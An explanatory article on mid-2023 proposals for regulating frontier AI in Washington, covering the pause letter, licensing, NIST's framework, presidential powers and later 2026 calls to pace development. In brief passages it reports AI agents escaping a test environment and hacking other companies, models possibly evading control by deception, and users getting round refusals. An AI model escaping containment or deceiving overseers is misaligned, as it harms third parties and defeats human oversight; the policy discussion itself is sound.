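# Proposals for regulating frontier AI models in Washington in mid-2023

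## Frontier models and federal powers in early 2023

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules that governments have adopted or considered for the most capable artificial intelligence models. In the United States, it took shape between March and October 2023, when companies, researchers, campaigners and senators presented competing plans to federal officials. One called for a pause in training. Others proposed a licensing agency, tests for dangerous abilities, reporting duties for the largest training runs, standards built on existing government guidance, or industry self-governance. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which imposed reporting duties on developers but did not create a licence. The plans had much in common, but differed mainly in how much a developer would have to do before training or releasing a model, and in whether the government already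 had the legal power to require it.

### Foundation models and the "frontier" class

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. They learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text and computer code. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) stresses that this simple method produces models that can answer questions, translate, summarise and write code. Whereas a system that recommends internet videos does one job, a developer can put a single foundation model into a chatbot, sell other firms access to it for their own software, or publish it for anyone to download.

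Models of this kind had existed for some years before politicians paid them much attention. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use in a web browser, on 30 November 2022, and a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. By May, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Congress was racing to respond. Two Senate committees held AI hearings on 16 May, one on rules for private companies and the other on the government's own use of the technology. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the first by playing a recorded statement that AI had written and voiced. Several senators at the first hearing said they wanted to learn from Congress's treatment of social media companies, which it had shielded from liability in the 1990s. They now thought Congress had protected those companies too much.

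Most AI rules, existing or proposed, attached to a use: AI in policing, say, or in critical infrastructure. A foundation model fits this approach badly because its developer does not know who will use it or for what. Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, therefore wanted regulators to look at the model itself, and they marked off a class for the purpose. A frontier model, in their definition, is a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They gave four examples of such capabilities:

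- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons;
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals;
- mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented and possibly catastrophic power;
- evading human control by deception.

The word "could" is important in this definition. Anderljung and colleagues granted that the models on the market in 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities this severe, but they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might. Their definition also excludes narrow systems, even lethal ones. For example, researchers had already used a drug-discovery program to search for poisons and obtained more than 40,000 candidate molecules. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such a program to more targeted rules because, they argued, its maker can foresee the harm.

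They gave three reasons for treating the frontier class differently from other software. The first was that new abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, seemed to arrive suddenly. They acknowledged that other researchers disputed this finding. Their argument does not depend on it, however, because models also gain abilities after release. Users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at some problems, and a customer can train a model further or connect it to a search engine.

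Safeguards were also unreliable. Developers trained their models to refuse harmful requests, but users kept finding prompts that got around the refusals. Finally, models could spread beyond their developers' control. The most advanced ones cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a model than build one. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within a week users had posted its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) on several websites. Rules on how a model is used would not stop someone who already had a copy and intended to ignore them.

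One reply, which comes partly from the same authors, is that the law should keep pursuing the people who misuse models, because whether an output does harm often depends on context that a developer cannot see. The same skill at copywriting can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. This reply is strong for everyday harms but much weaker for a weapon that a single user could build before any authority noticed. The argument for a frontier class therefore depends on whether models will in fact give people that kind of help.

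Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise to serve as law. They suggested training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as one starting point. Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), uses its own term, "dual-use foundation model". Such a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's three examples closely resemble those in the white paper, including the phrase about deception, but omit disinformation. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

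### Four tools, from lightest to heaviest

The lightest tool is the standard, a written description of good practice that a developer may ignore until a law, a contract or a customer demands compliance. Since the 1980s, European Union product safety law has set general requirements, such as that a product be sufficiently robust, and technical standards have specified what they mean in detail. For frontier models, such detailed standards hardly existed in 2023. As Anderljung and colleagues noted, nobody had a comprehensive set of methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, so even a willing company would have struggled to show that it met a standard for them.

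Registration and reporting go a step further. The developer must tell the government about a training run, a model or its test results, but needs no permission to proceed. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 similarly requires publicly traded American companies to disclose financial information every quarter and every year, but they can continue operating after reporting poor results. The burdens are paperwork and the exposure of secrets. A government file on the most advanced models would attract spies, so Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to collect only what they clearly needed and to show it to few people.

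A duty to test constrains a developer more, because the company must look for faults it might prefer not to find. Carmakers in the United States crash-test new cars against federal safety standards and certify the results themselves, without waiting for an official's approval. The 2023 proposals for AI relied on two sorts of test. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers check whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military and computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker. Biden's order defines it more loosely, as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's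 Executive Order* points out that this definition covers work that involves no simulated attack and flaws unrelated to security. A company could thus meet a red-teaming requirement with exercises that a security specialist would not call red-teaming. How much any testing duty constrains a company also depends on what happens after a bad result, and a rule can let the company decide that.

Licensing is the most restrictive of the four. It forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until the government has given permission. A manufacturer may not sell a new drug, for example, until it has properly tested the drug and the regulator has agreed. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who testified on 16 May, proposed the Food and Drug Administration as a model for AI, with developers required to show that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. The main argument for licensing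 is that it applies before any harm is done, whereas ordinary enforcement fines a company after it has broken a rule, which is too late if no fine could undo the harm. The main objection is that every applicant has to wait, including the many whose models would have harmed nobody.

The government can require a licence to deploy a model or to develop one. A deployment licence covers release to the public, as with drugs. A development licence covers training and has fewer precedents. One precedent is the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs before anyone may fly it, because a test flight can kill people before the aircraft is for sale. Anderljung and colleagues saw a similar case for frontier models, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally. But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and feared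 that requiring a licence for the systems of 2023 would impose burdens out of proportion to the danger.

### What the government could do without a new law

No federal statute in early 2023 specifically addressed frontier models. Officials who wanted to act had to rely on their existing powers, which fell well short of what licensing would require.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory agency within the Commerce Department, could supply standards and testing methods. In January 2023 it issued its AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote at the direction of Congress and presented as voluntary guidance. NIST does not regulate industries or make anyone follow its standards, according to the IEEE profile *NIST*.

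Other agencies did have enforcement powers over harms that Congress had already named. On 25 April 2023 the heads of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division declared that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other practice. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues gave examples in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*. A lender cannot excuse an unlawful credit decision by saying that its software is too complex to explain. Fair-housing law covers algorithms that screen tenants. The FTC had also made companies destroy algorithms trained on data that they should not have collected.

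That last remedy is severe, which shows that existing law had some force. But these agencies police discrimination, deception and unfair competition, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen may involve none of them. The FTC came closest to addressing such a risk when it warned that a company might break the law by deploying AI before assessing and mitigating the risks. The four officials claimed no new powers. WilmerHale's *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* (2023) found nothing new in the statement and read it as a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely in the near term.

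An executive order can direct federal agencies and bind private companies, but only if the president draws on a power granted by the Constitution or an act of Congress. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, traces the modern test to a case from the Korean War. President Harry Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled the order unconstitutional. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion sorted presidential actions into three groups, which courts still use. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other methods that Truman had not used.

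Jackson's scheme explains much of what was possible in 2023. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president several powers over industry for national defence. Donald Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. The act also lets the president require information from companies. Biden's order used that power to require reports from AI developers, which put the requirement in Jackson's first and safest group. No AI statute gave similar authority for a rule forbidding companies to train models without a licence.

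A president could not set up the agency to issue one either. Federal agencies have only the authority that Congress gives them. According to *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (Cole, 2018), the executive branch itself has concluded that a president generally cannot create a new office headed by a principal officer, meaning one who reports directly to the president and needs Senate confirmation. Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency by a reorganisation plan, but the statute that allowed this has since expired. A new agency would also need funding from Congress, because officials may not spend money that Congress has not appropriated.

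Department heads have more freedom within their own departments. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) describes how they have long used a general "housekeeping" statute to open new offices and delegate work to them. The Commerce Department could therefore create an AI safety institute within NIST without new legislation. But such an office has no more power than its parent agency, and NIST had no power to compel companies to do anything.

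Even a lawful executive order has two weaknesses. Biden's order excludes independent regulatory agencies from its definition of "agency", so its instructions to agencies did not bind the FTC, one of the few bodies with real enforcement powers. A later president can also revoke an order just by signing another, as Trump did with Biden's in January 2025. Trump's own AI safety order of June 2026 relies on the companies' voluntary cooperation, and its text rules out reading it as authorising mandatory licensing, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

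### Main events, March to October 2023

- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 25 April: Four federal enforcement bodies declare that existing law covers AI.
- 16 May: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testifies in favour of a licensing agency before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.
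- 22 May: OpenAI proposes an international authority to inspect the most capable systems.
- 25 May: Microsoft publishes its own plan, which includes licences for the most capable models.
- 6 July: Anderljung and colleagues release their white paper on frontier AI regulation.
- 21 July: The White House announces voluntary safety commitments by seven AI companies.
- 26 July: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.
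- 8 September: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announce a framework for a licensing law.
- 30 October: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.

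## The Future of Life Institute's pause letter and policy recommendations

The first and most drastic of the 2023 plans was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from new technology. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every important developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

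The laboratories were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outsiders would audit the results. Any system that followed the protocols had to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The institute quoted OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power used to create new models, and said that point had come.

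The letter called for a pause of at least six months. In a policy paper three weeks later, the institute described a pause that would last until the laboratories had protocols that met the reasonable-doubt standard. Taken literally, this condition would probably have made the pause an indefinite ban, because no comprehensive tests for dangerous capabilities existed yet.

### The signatories and the GPT-4 line

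The letter reached the press on 29 March, by which time more than 1,100 people had signed it, according to Fortune (2023). They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that institute staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. Everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. Some early signatures were false because the letter leaked before its release and pranksters added people who had never agreed to sign. The letter had 31,810 signatures in August 2026. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies would have had to pause, did not sign.

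The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In its FAQs, the institute suggested measuring power by training compute, which most researchers considered a good proxy, and proposed that the pause apply to training runs above some threshold. It gave no number, and OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4. The institute's policy paper relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, who put GPT-4's training compute at roughly eight times that of the next largest model and about seventy times that of GPT-3. To enforce a limit at GPT-4's level, officials would have needed the true figure from OpenAI, and then information from data centres to see who was exceeding it.

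### What the institute asked of governments

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter listed in one sentence the institutions that governments should build. The institute expanded this list on 12 April in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which makes seven recommendations for governments to follow whether or not the laboratories pause.

The institute proposed that Congress forbid the deployment of certain systems until an accredited outside auditor had certified them, in effect a deployment licence issued by private auditors. Auditors would test for unethical behaviour and possible use as a weapon, and would certify a system only if its developer showed that it had reduced the risks and disclosed those that remained. The institute took the idea from the European Union's draft AI Act and contrasted it with NIST's voluntary framework, under which an organisation may identify a risk to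 society and accept it. The requirement would have covered general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of compute, and any system likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing, so it could have applied to a credit-scoring program as well as to GPT-4's successor.

**Access to computing power.** The institute went further here by proposing a rule that would apply before training. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment, with a detailed plan for reducing harm, before they could obtain large amounts of specialised computing power. Officials would have to monitor data centres and require chips whose built-in software could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. They would also have to extend know-your-customer rules, which make suppliers verify their customers' identities, to cloud providers and large sellers of computing hardware. Since 2022 the Commerce Department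 had required licences to export advanced chips to certain destinations, but those rules did not cover training inside the United States, and Chinese companies had avoided them by renting computers from cloud providers.

The institute adopted the economist Anton Korinek's 2021 Brookings Institution blueprint for a national agency. The agency would decide which systems to oversee, require impact assessments, audit companies and act on the dangers it found. Auditors of biomedical systems, for instance, would check whether the software could create new pathogens. The institute added a register of AI accidents, such as wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. Congress would have had to create the agency, and Representative Ted Lieu had announced a bill for a commission that would work towards one.

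The institute proposed that legislatures make developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable for harm, so that a victim would not need to prove carelessness. If a developer had authorised another company to use its model, a victim could claim the full damages from either of them. The institute's reasoning fits this rule poorly. It wanted developers to pay for failing to take proper care, which ordinary negligence law already requires, whereas strict liability also makes a developer pay when it took every precaution.

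To address model leaks, the institute proposed that governments require developers to watermark their models, either by hiding information in the parameters or by training the model to respond to secret trigger data. A developer could then trace a stolen copy and sue whoever leaked it. The institute had Meta's LLaMA in mind, whose leaker Meta still had not identified. A watermark might deter an employee or an approved researcher from leaking a model, but it could not recall copies that others had already downloaded.

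The Future of Life Institute wanted Congress to spend more on three safety problems: making AI systems follow their designers' intentions, making them reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and explaining how they reach their outputs. It contrasted nearly $100 billion of private AI investment in 2022 with an estimated 100 full-time safety researchers worldwide, though it acknowledged that the estimate of researchers was probably too low. If governments built national AI laboratories, the institute wanted at least a quarter of the resources to go to safety.

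The Future of Life Institute wanted officials to fund standards for showing where a picture or text came from, and legislatures to require chatbots to identify themselves, as California had done in 2019. It also wanted companies to tell users when a system had a conflict of interest, for example if a travel assistant favoured one airline. Under its proposals, a financial adviser or lawyer who relied on AI would have to prove that the software met the same standards of loyalty and care as a human professional, or take responsibility for its failures.

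The institute conceded that governments might not carry out all of its recommendations within six months. Most of them did not depend on a pause, and several resembled proposals that companies and senators made later that year without calling for one.

### Objections and replies

Many critics thought a pause was unenforceable. The institute replied that very few companies could train such models and that their leaders would privately welcome a pause but feared losing ground to competitors. It argued that a public commitment by all of them would remove this fear. This account of the companies' motives is plausible, but it does not explain which company would commit first. Three years later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened the same dispute to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate even though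 all would gain if everyone cooperated. Only a moratorium could have broken the deadlock, and that needed a new law. By 30 May 2023, the institute saw no hint of even a slowdown, according to its *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023).

Others warned that a pause would let China catch up. The institute answered that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win by building an uncontrollable system. Cottier's estimate, which put GPT-4 well ahead of every other known model, supports the first point. But the reply works only if the pause ends on time, not if it continues until developers can prove their systems safe.

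Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where developers needed to pause. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so a six-month pause might have had little effect on the company. The institute had by then proposed a compute threshold but had not given a number, so the criticism was fair. A compute threshold would also have stopped every large training run, whether or not it was dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the calls for a moratorium were not tied to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A pause triggered by such a finding would have been easier to justify, but the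 paper found only one introductory work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

The sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited as support. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, which is listed first in the letter's first footnote. Within days of the letter's release, they objected that talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic text and concentrating power. They wanted regulation that forced companies to be open about their data and models.

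The institute denied that anyone had to choose between addressing existing harms and future risks. It listed discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power among its concerns, and pointed to its support for NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act. Its policy paper partly supports this claim, since the proposed auditing and chatbot rules would have applied to harms that already existed. But none of the seven recommendations directly addresses the taking of data or the treatment of the workers who label it. The letter's language about minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" also made it easy to overlook the more ordinary proposals.

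Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, later raised a further objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. The models of that year could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying them for such faults was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a strong argument against pausing for technical research, but a weaker one against the institute's other purpose, which was to give governments time to build agencies and write rules.

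### Later calls to ban or slow development

In October 2025 the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would surpass human intellectual abilities. The ban would end only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build such a system safely and controllably. The 2023 letter would have halted the next generation of models for a limited time, whereas the statement would not restrict existing kinds of model and sets no end date. This may have made the statement easier to sign. By August 2026 it had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the letter. But the ban would be no easier to enforce, because officials would have to recognise in advance which training run might produce a superintelligence.

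On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories published the next appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison 2026). They did not ask anyone to pause, as the institute had in 2023, but their request addresses the objection that nobody could enforce a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the request and said it believed the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able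 to Pace*). The institute had quoted a similar OpenAI statement in 2023.

Amodei's essay followed in September. He had changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of agents could misbehave together. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, to check its safety practices;
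- common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, with government support where the law stood in the way;
- an attempt to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. The evaluators would supply the verification that the 2023 letter had called for but never described. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei did not want training to halt, however, and that he wanted to protect the American lead over China by restricting chips. Altman and Musk backed him. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

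On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The same day, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The company added that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had hurt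 its competitive position.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asked whether Amodei would want a pause if China and every other relevant party joined it, which Amodei had left open. If he would, his main disagreement with the 2023 letter is about feasibility. If not, he should rest his case on his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, though thezvi found little argument for that belief.

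Some politicians now want more than the institute requested in 2023. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause development of other advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

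## Building on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

Other groups preferred to build on existing government guidance rather than seek a pause or a ban, which would have required new legal powers. NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023, two months before the pause letter. It explains how an organisation can find and measure the risks of an AI system and decide what to do about them. NIST wrote it under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, after a formal request for information, three workshops and two drafts for public comment.

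### How the framework works

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It wrote for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any industry. A trustworthy AI system, in its account, has seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable: it does what its makers intended, and does so consistently;
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
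- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from failures;
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them;
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's identities and personal information;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

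In NIST's framework, validity and reliability are the foundation for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce. NIST gives no formula for settling such conflicts and leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment.

The practical part of the framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for those risks, and under Manage, it responds to them. Govern applies throughout the other three, and NIST expects most organisations to begin there and then move to Map. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short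 description of a desired result, such as executives taking responsibility for decisions about AI risks.

NIST states that the outcomes listed in its AI Risk Management Framework are not a checklist and that an organisation may choose only some of them. The framework is voluntary and contains no procedure for checking whether an organisation that claims to follow it does so.

### A chatbot that gives weapons advice

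Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and its staff worry that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the framework's Govern function, the company would put executives in charge of the decision, arrange testing and collect comments from outsiders. It would also decide how much effort to put into the problem based on its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to bear to reach its goals. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance. Where no law or industry guideline sets one, as with a chatbot's knowledge of weapons in 2023, NIST says the organisation should define a reasonable one itself.

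The staff would then use Map to describe the chatbot's purposes, likely users and limits, and to estimate the probability and size of each possible harm. NIST suggests basing these estimates on expected use, experience with similar systems, public reports of incidents and outside feedback. These sources suit a program that sorts job applications but offer little help with an attack that has never happened, so the company's estimate would be largely a guess. NIST still expects the company to make an initial decision at this point about whether to go ahead.

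The framework's Measure function gives the least detailed guidance on this risk. The company would test for the most serious dangers first, before release and regularly afterwards, with help from independent assessors or from employees who had not built the system. It would record any risk that it could not measure. Before a chatbot is released, the results should show that the remaining risk is within the company's tolerance. But NIST does not specify which questions to ask the chatbot, who should judge the answers or what score should cause alarm. One company could spend an afternoon asking the chatbot about pathogens and another could hire biologists for six months, and both could report that they had measured the risk. NIST itself lists the lack of agreed measurement methods among the main obstacles to managing AI risk, and warns that laboratory results may differ from what happens in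 real use.

Under the Manage function, the company would decide whether to proceed with development or release. It could reduce, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. It would document any remaining risk, monitor the chatbot after release, keep a means of switching it off and tell affected people about incidents, but it would have no duty to tell the government anything.

One passage of the framework is much stricter than its reputation. It says that if a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage them. This covers training as well as release, so in principle NIST had endorsed stopping work on a dangerous model before the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. But NIST did not say how probable a catastrophe must be before a company has to stop, and it left the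 company to judge. Two developers with identical test results could therefore both follow the framework, and one could release its model while the other abandoned it.

### Proposals to fund the framework and extend it

Anthropic focused on the lack of tests for AI systems. In April 2023 it asked the congressional subcommittees that handle NIST's budget to raise spending on the agency's AI programmes by $15 million above the fiscal year 2023 level and to add 22 posts, which would have doubled the staff. Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) includes in these totals the $5 million and roughly 11 posts that NIST had already requested, so Anthropic sought about $10 million and 11 posts beyond NIST's own request.

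Anthropic reviewed NIST's past budget requests and found that fiscal year 2020 was the last year for which Congress fully met the agency's request for AI staff and funding. Staff numbers had been flat since the start of 2022. NIST had also begun asking for less, requesting $25 million for its AI work in fiscal year 2021 but an increase of only $5 million for 2024. The figures are approximate because NIST combined AI with other programmes in some years.

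With the extra money, NIST would catalogue the tests that companies and academics already used, check whether they were scientifically valid and design better ones. It would also write disclosure standards and keep the framework up to date. Anthropic's most specific suggestion was a testbed for large language models, similar to NIST's existing Face Recognition Vendor Test. Anthropic thought that test had made products safer by getting developers to compete. Developers could choose to submit their language models to the new testbed, learn about dangers before release and see how their models compared with the state of the art.

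Microsoft made the framework the first point of its blueprint of 25 May, which also proposed licences for the most capable models. The company promised to implement the framework and suggested that governments write it into procurement rules. Firms selling AI to federal agencies would then have had to follow the framework, which would have stayed voluntary for everyone else.

NIST began its own extension of the framework four weeks later, on 22 June, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a public working group on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). Its members, volunteers from industry, universities and government, would first advise on how organisations could apply the framework to such systems. NIST had allowed for this in January, when it invited "profiles" that adapt the framework to a particular use or technology and mentioned large language models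 as a possible subject.

Senators Jerry Moran, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act on 2 November 2023, three days after Biden signed his executive order. It would have required federal agencies to apply the framework to their own AI and would have extended it to their suppliers through procurement rules. Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced a House version in January 2024. Neither bill would have bound developers with no government customers, and neither became law.

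### Whether a voluntary standard was a good place to start

Congress had already authorised the framework, and companies and researchers had helped to shape it, so nobody needed to settle whether the government should be involved. Expanding the work would require only funding in an annual spending bill. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic called this a "shovel-ready" idea, in contrast to an international agency, a regulatory regime or a pause. "Here's a thing we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild," Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the publication. The request was also politically easy. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) points to bipartisan support for keeping America's lead in critical technologies, and the Moran–Warner bill later drew on similar support.

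Anthropic also argued that regulators need reliable measurements before they can regulate effectively. Anthropic (2023) told another Commerce Department agency in June that robust and comprehensive tests were still missing, so a licensing agency set up that summer would have had to approve or reject models without them. This is a convincing reason to fund NIST's work, but it does not show that voluntary standards are enough, because someone who accepts it can still want a licence, or a legal duty to test, as soon as the tests are ready. Microsoft supported both the framework and licensing in the same document. Anthropic also moved in that direction. According to Peter Wildeford's summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025), the company asked that NIST develop national security evaluations with developers, and that the government require testing before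 release once models reached a danger level defined in Anthropic's own safety policy.

The main objection was that a company could decline to take part. NIST conceded that using the framework alone would not give organisations the right incentives, and said that they also needed commitment from senior management. That commitment is a weak safeguard when a company is rushing to release a model ahead of its competitors and people outside the company would suffer most of the harm. The comparison with facial recognition does not fully answer the objection. Developers of those systems have a commercial reason to enter a public test, because customers want the most accurate product, but few people would choose a chatbot because it knows little about weapons.

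The framework addresses developers throughout, and its advice to stop when risks are unacceptable covers development, but critics could also say with some justice that NIST wrote more for organisations that use AI than for developers of general models. Much of the Map function depends on knowing the setting in which people will use a system, and NIST observed that developers often lack this information. A bank that buys a chatbot can describe its customers and their questions in some detail, but the developer of the underlying foundation model cannot. NIST's two example profiles were for hiring and fair housing, and its subcategory on pre-trained models is about monitoring them as components of another system.

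The proposed funding was also small. An extra $15 million was less than the cost of training one of the most advanced models of 2023, and it would have left NIST with a few dozen people to study the products of several of the world's richest companies. Congress could have corrected this by providing more than was requested. The framework's lack of a risk tolerance is harder to fix within NIST because the agency cannot impose one on companies. Someone with legal authority would have had to decide how much risk was acceptable.

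### The Generative AI Profile and the revision

On 26 July 2024, NIST published the Generative AI Profile, which drew on the working group's advice. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the profile's 12 risks. One is access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which covers the example of the weapons chatbot. Others include confabulation (false statements that a model presents as fact), harmful bias and weak information security.

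The Profile partly fills the gaps in the original framework. It suggests that developers set minimum thresholds for approving a release, plan tests of weapons and hacking capabilities before they build highly capable models, and prepare to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. But developers still choose the thresholds, and the Profile is as voluntary as the framework, so it puts no new pressure on careless companies.

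The next official change had little to do with frontier risks such as chatbots giving weapons advice. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework, according to a notice now placed above the original text of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). The obvious target is a category under Govern that gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The 2023 framework does not use the words "misinformation" or "climate change", although one subcategory covers assessing the environmental impact of model training.

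NIST had not published the revised version by August 2026, but it had continued to add to the existing one. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. The profile is aimed at infrastructure operators, so it is again guidance for organisations that use AI.

### NIST's current work on frontier models

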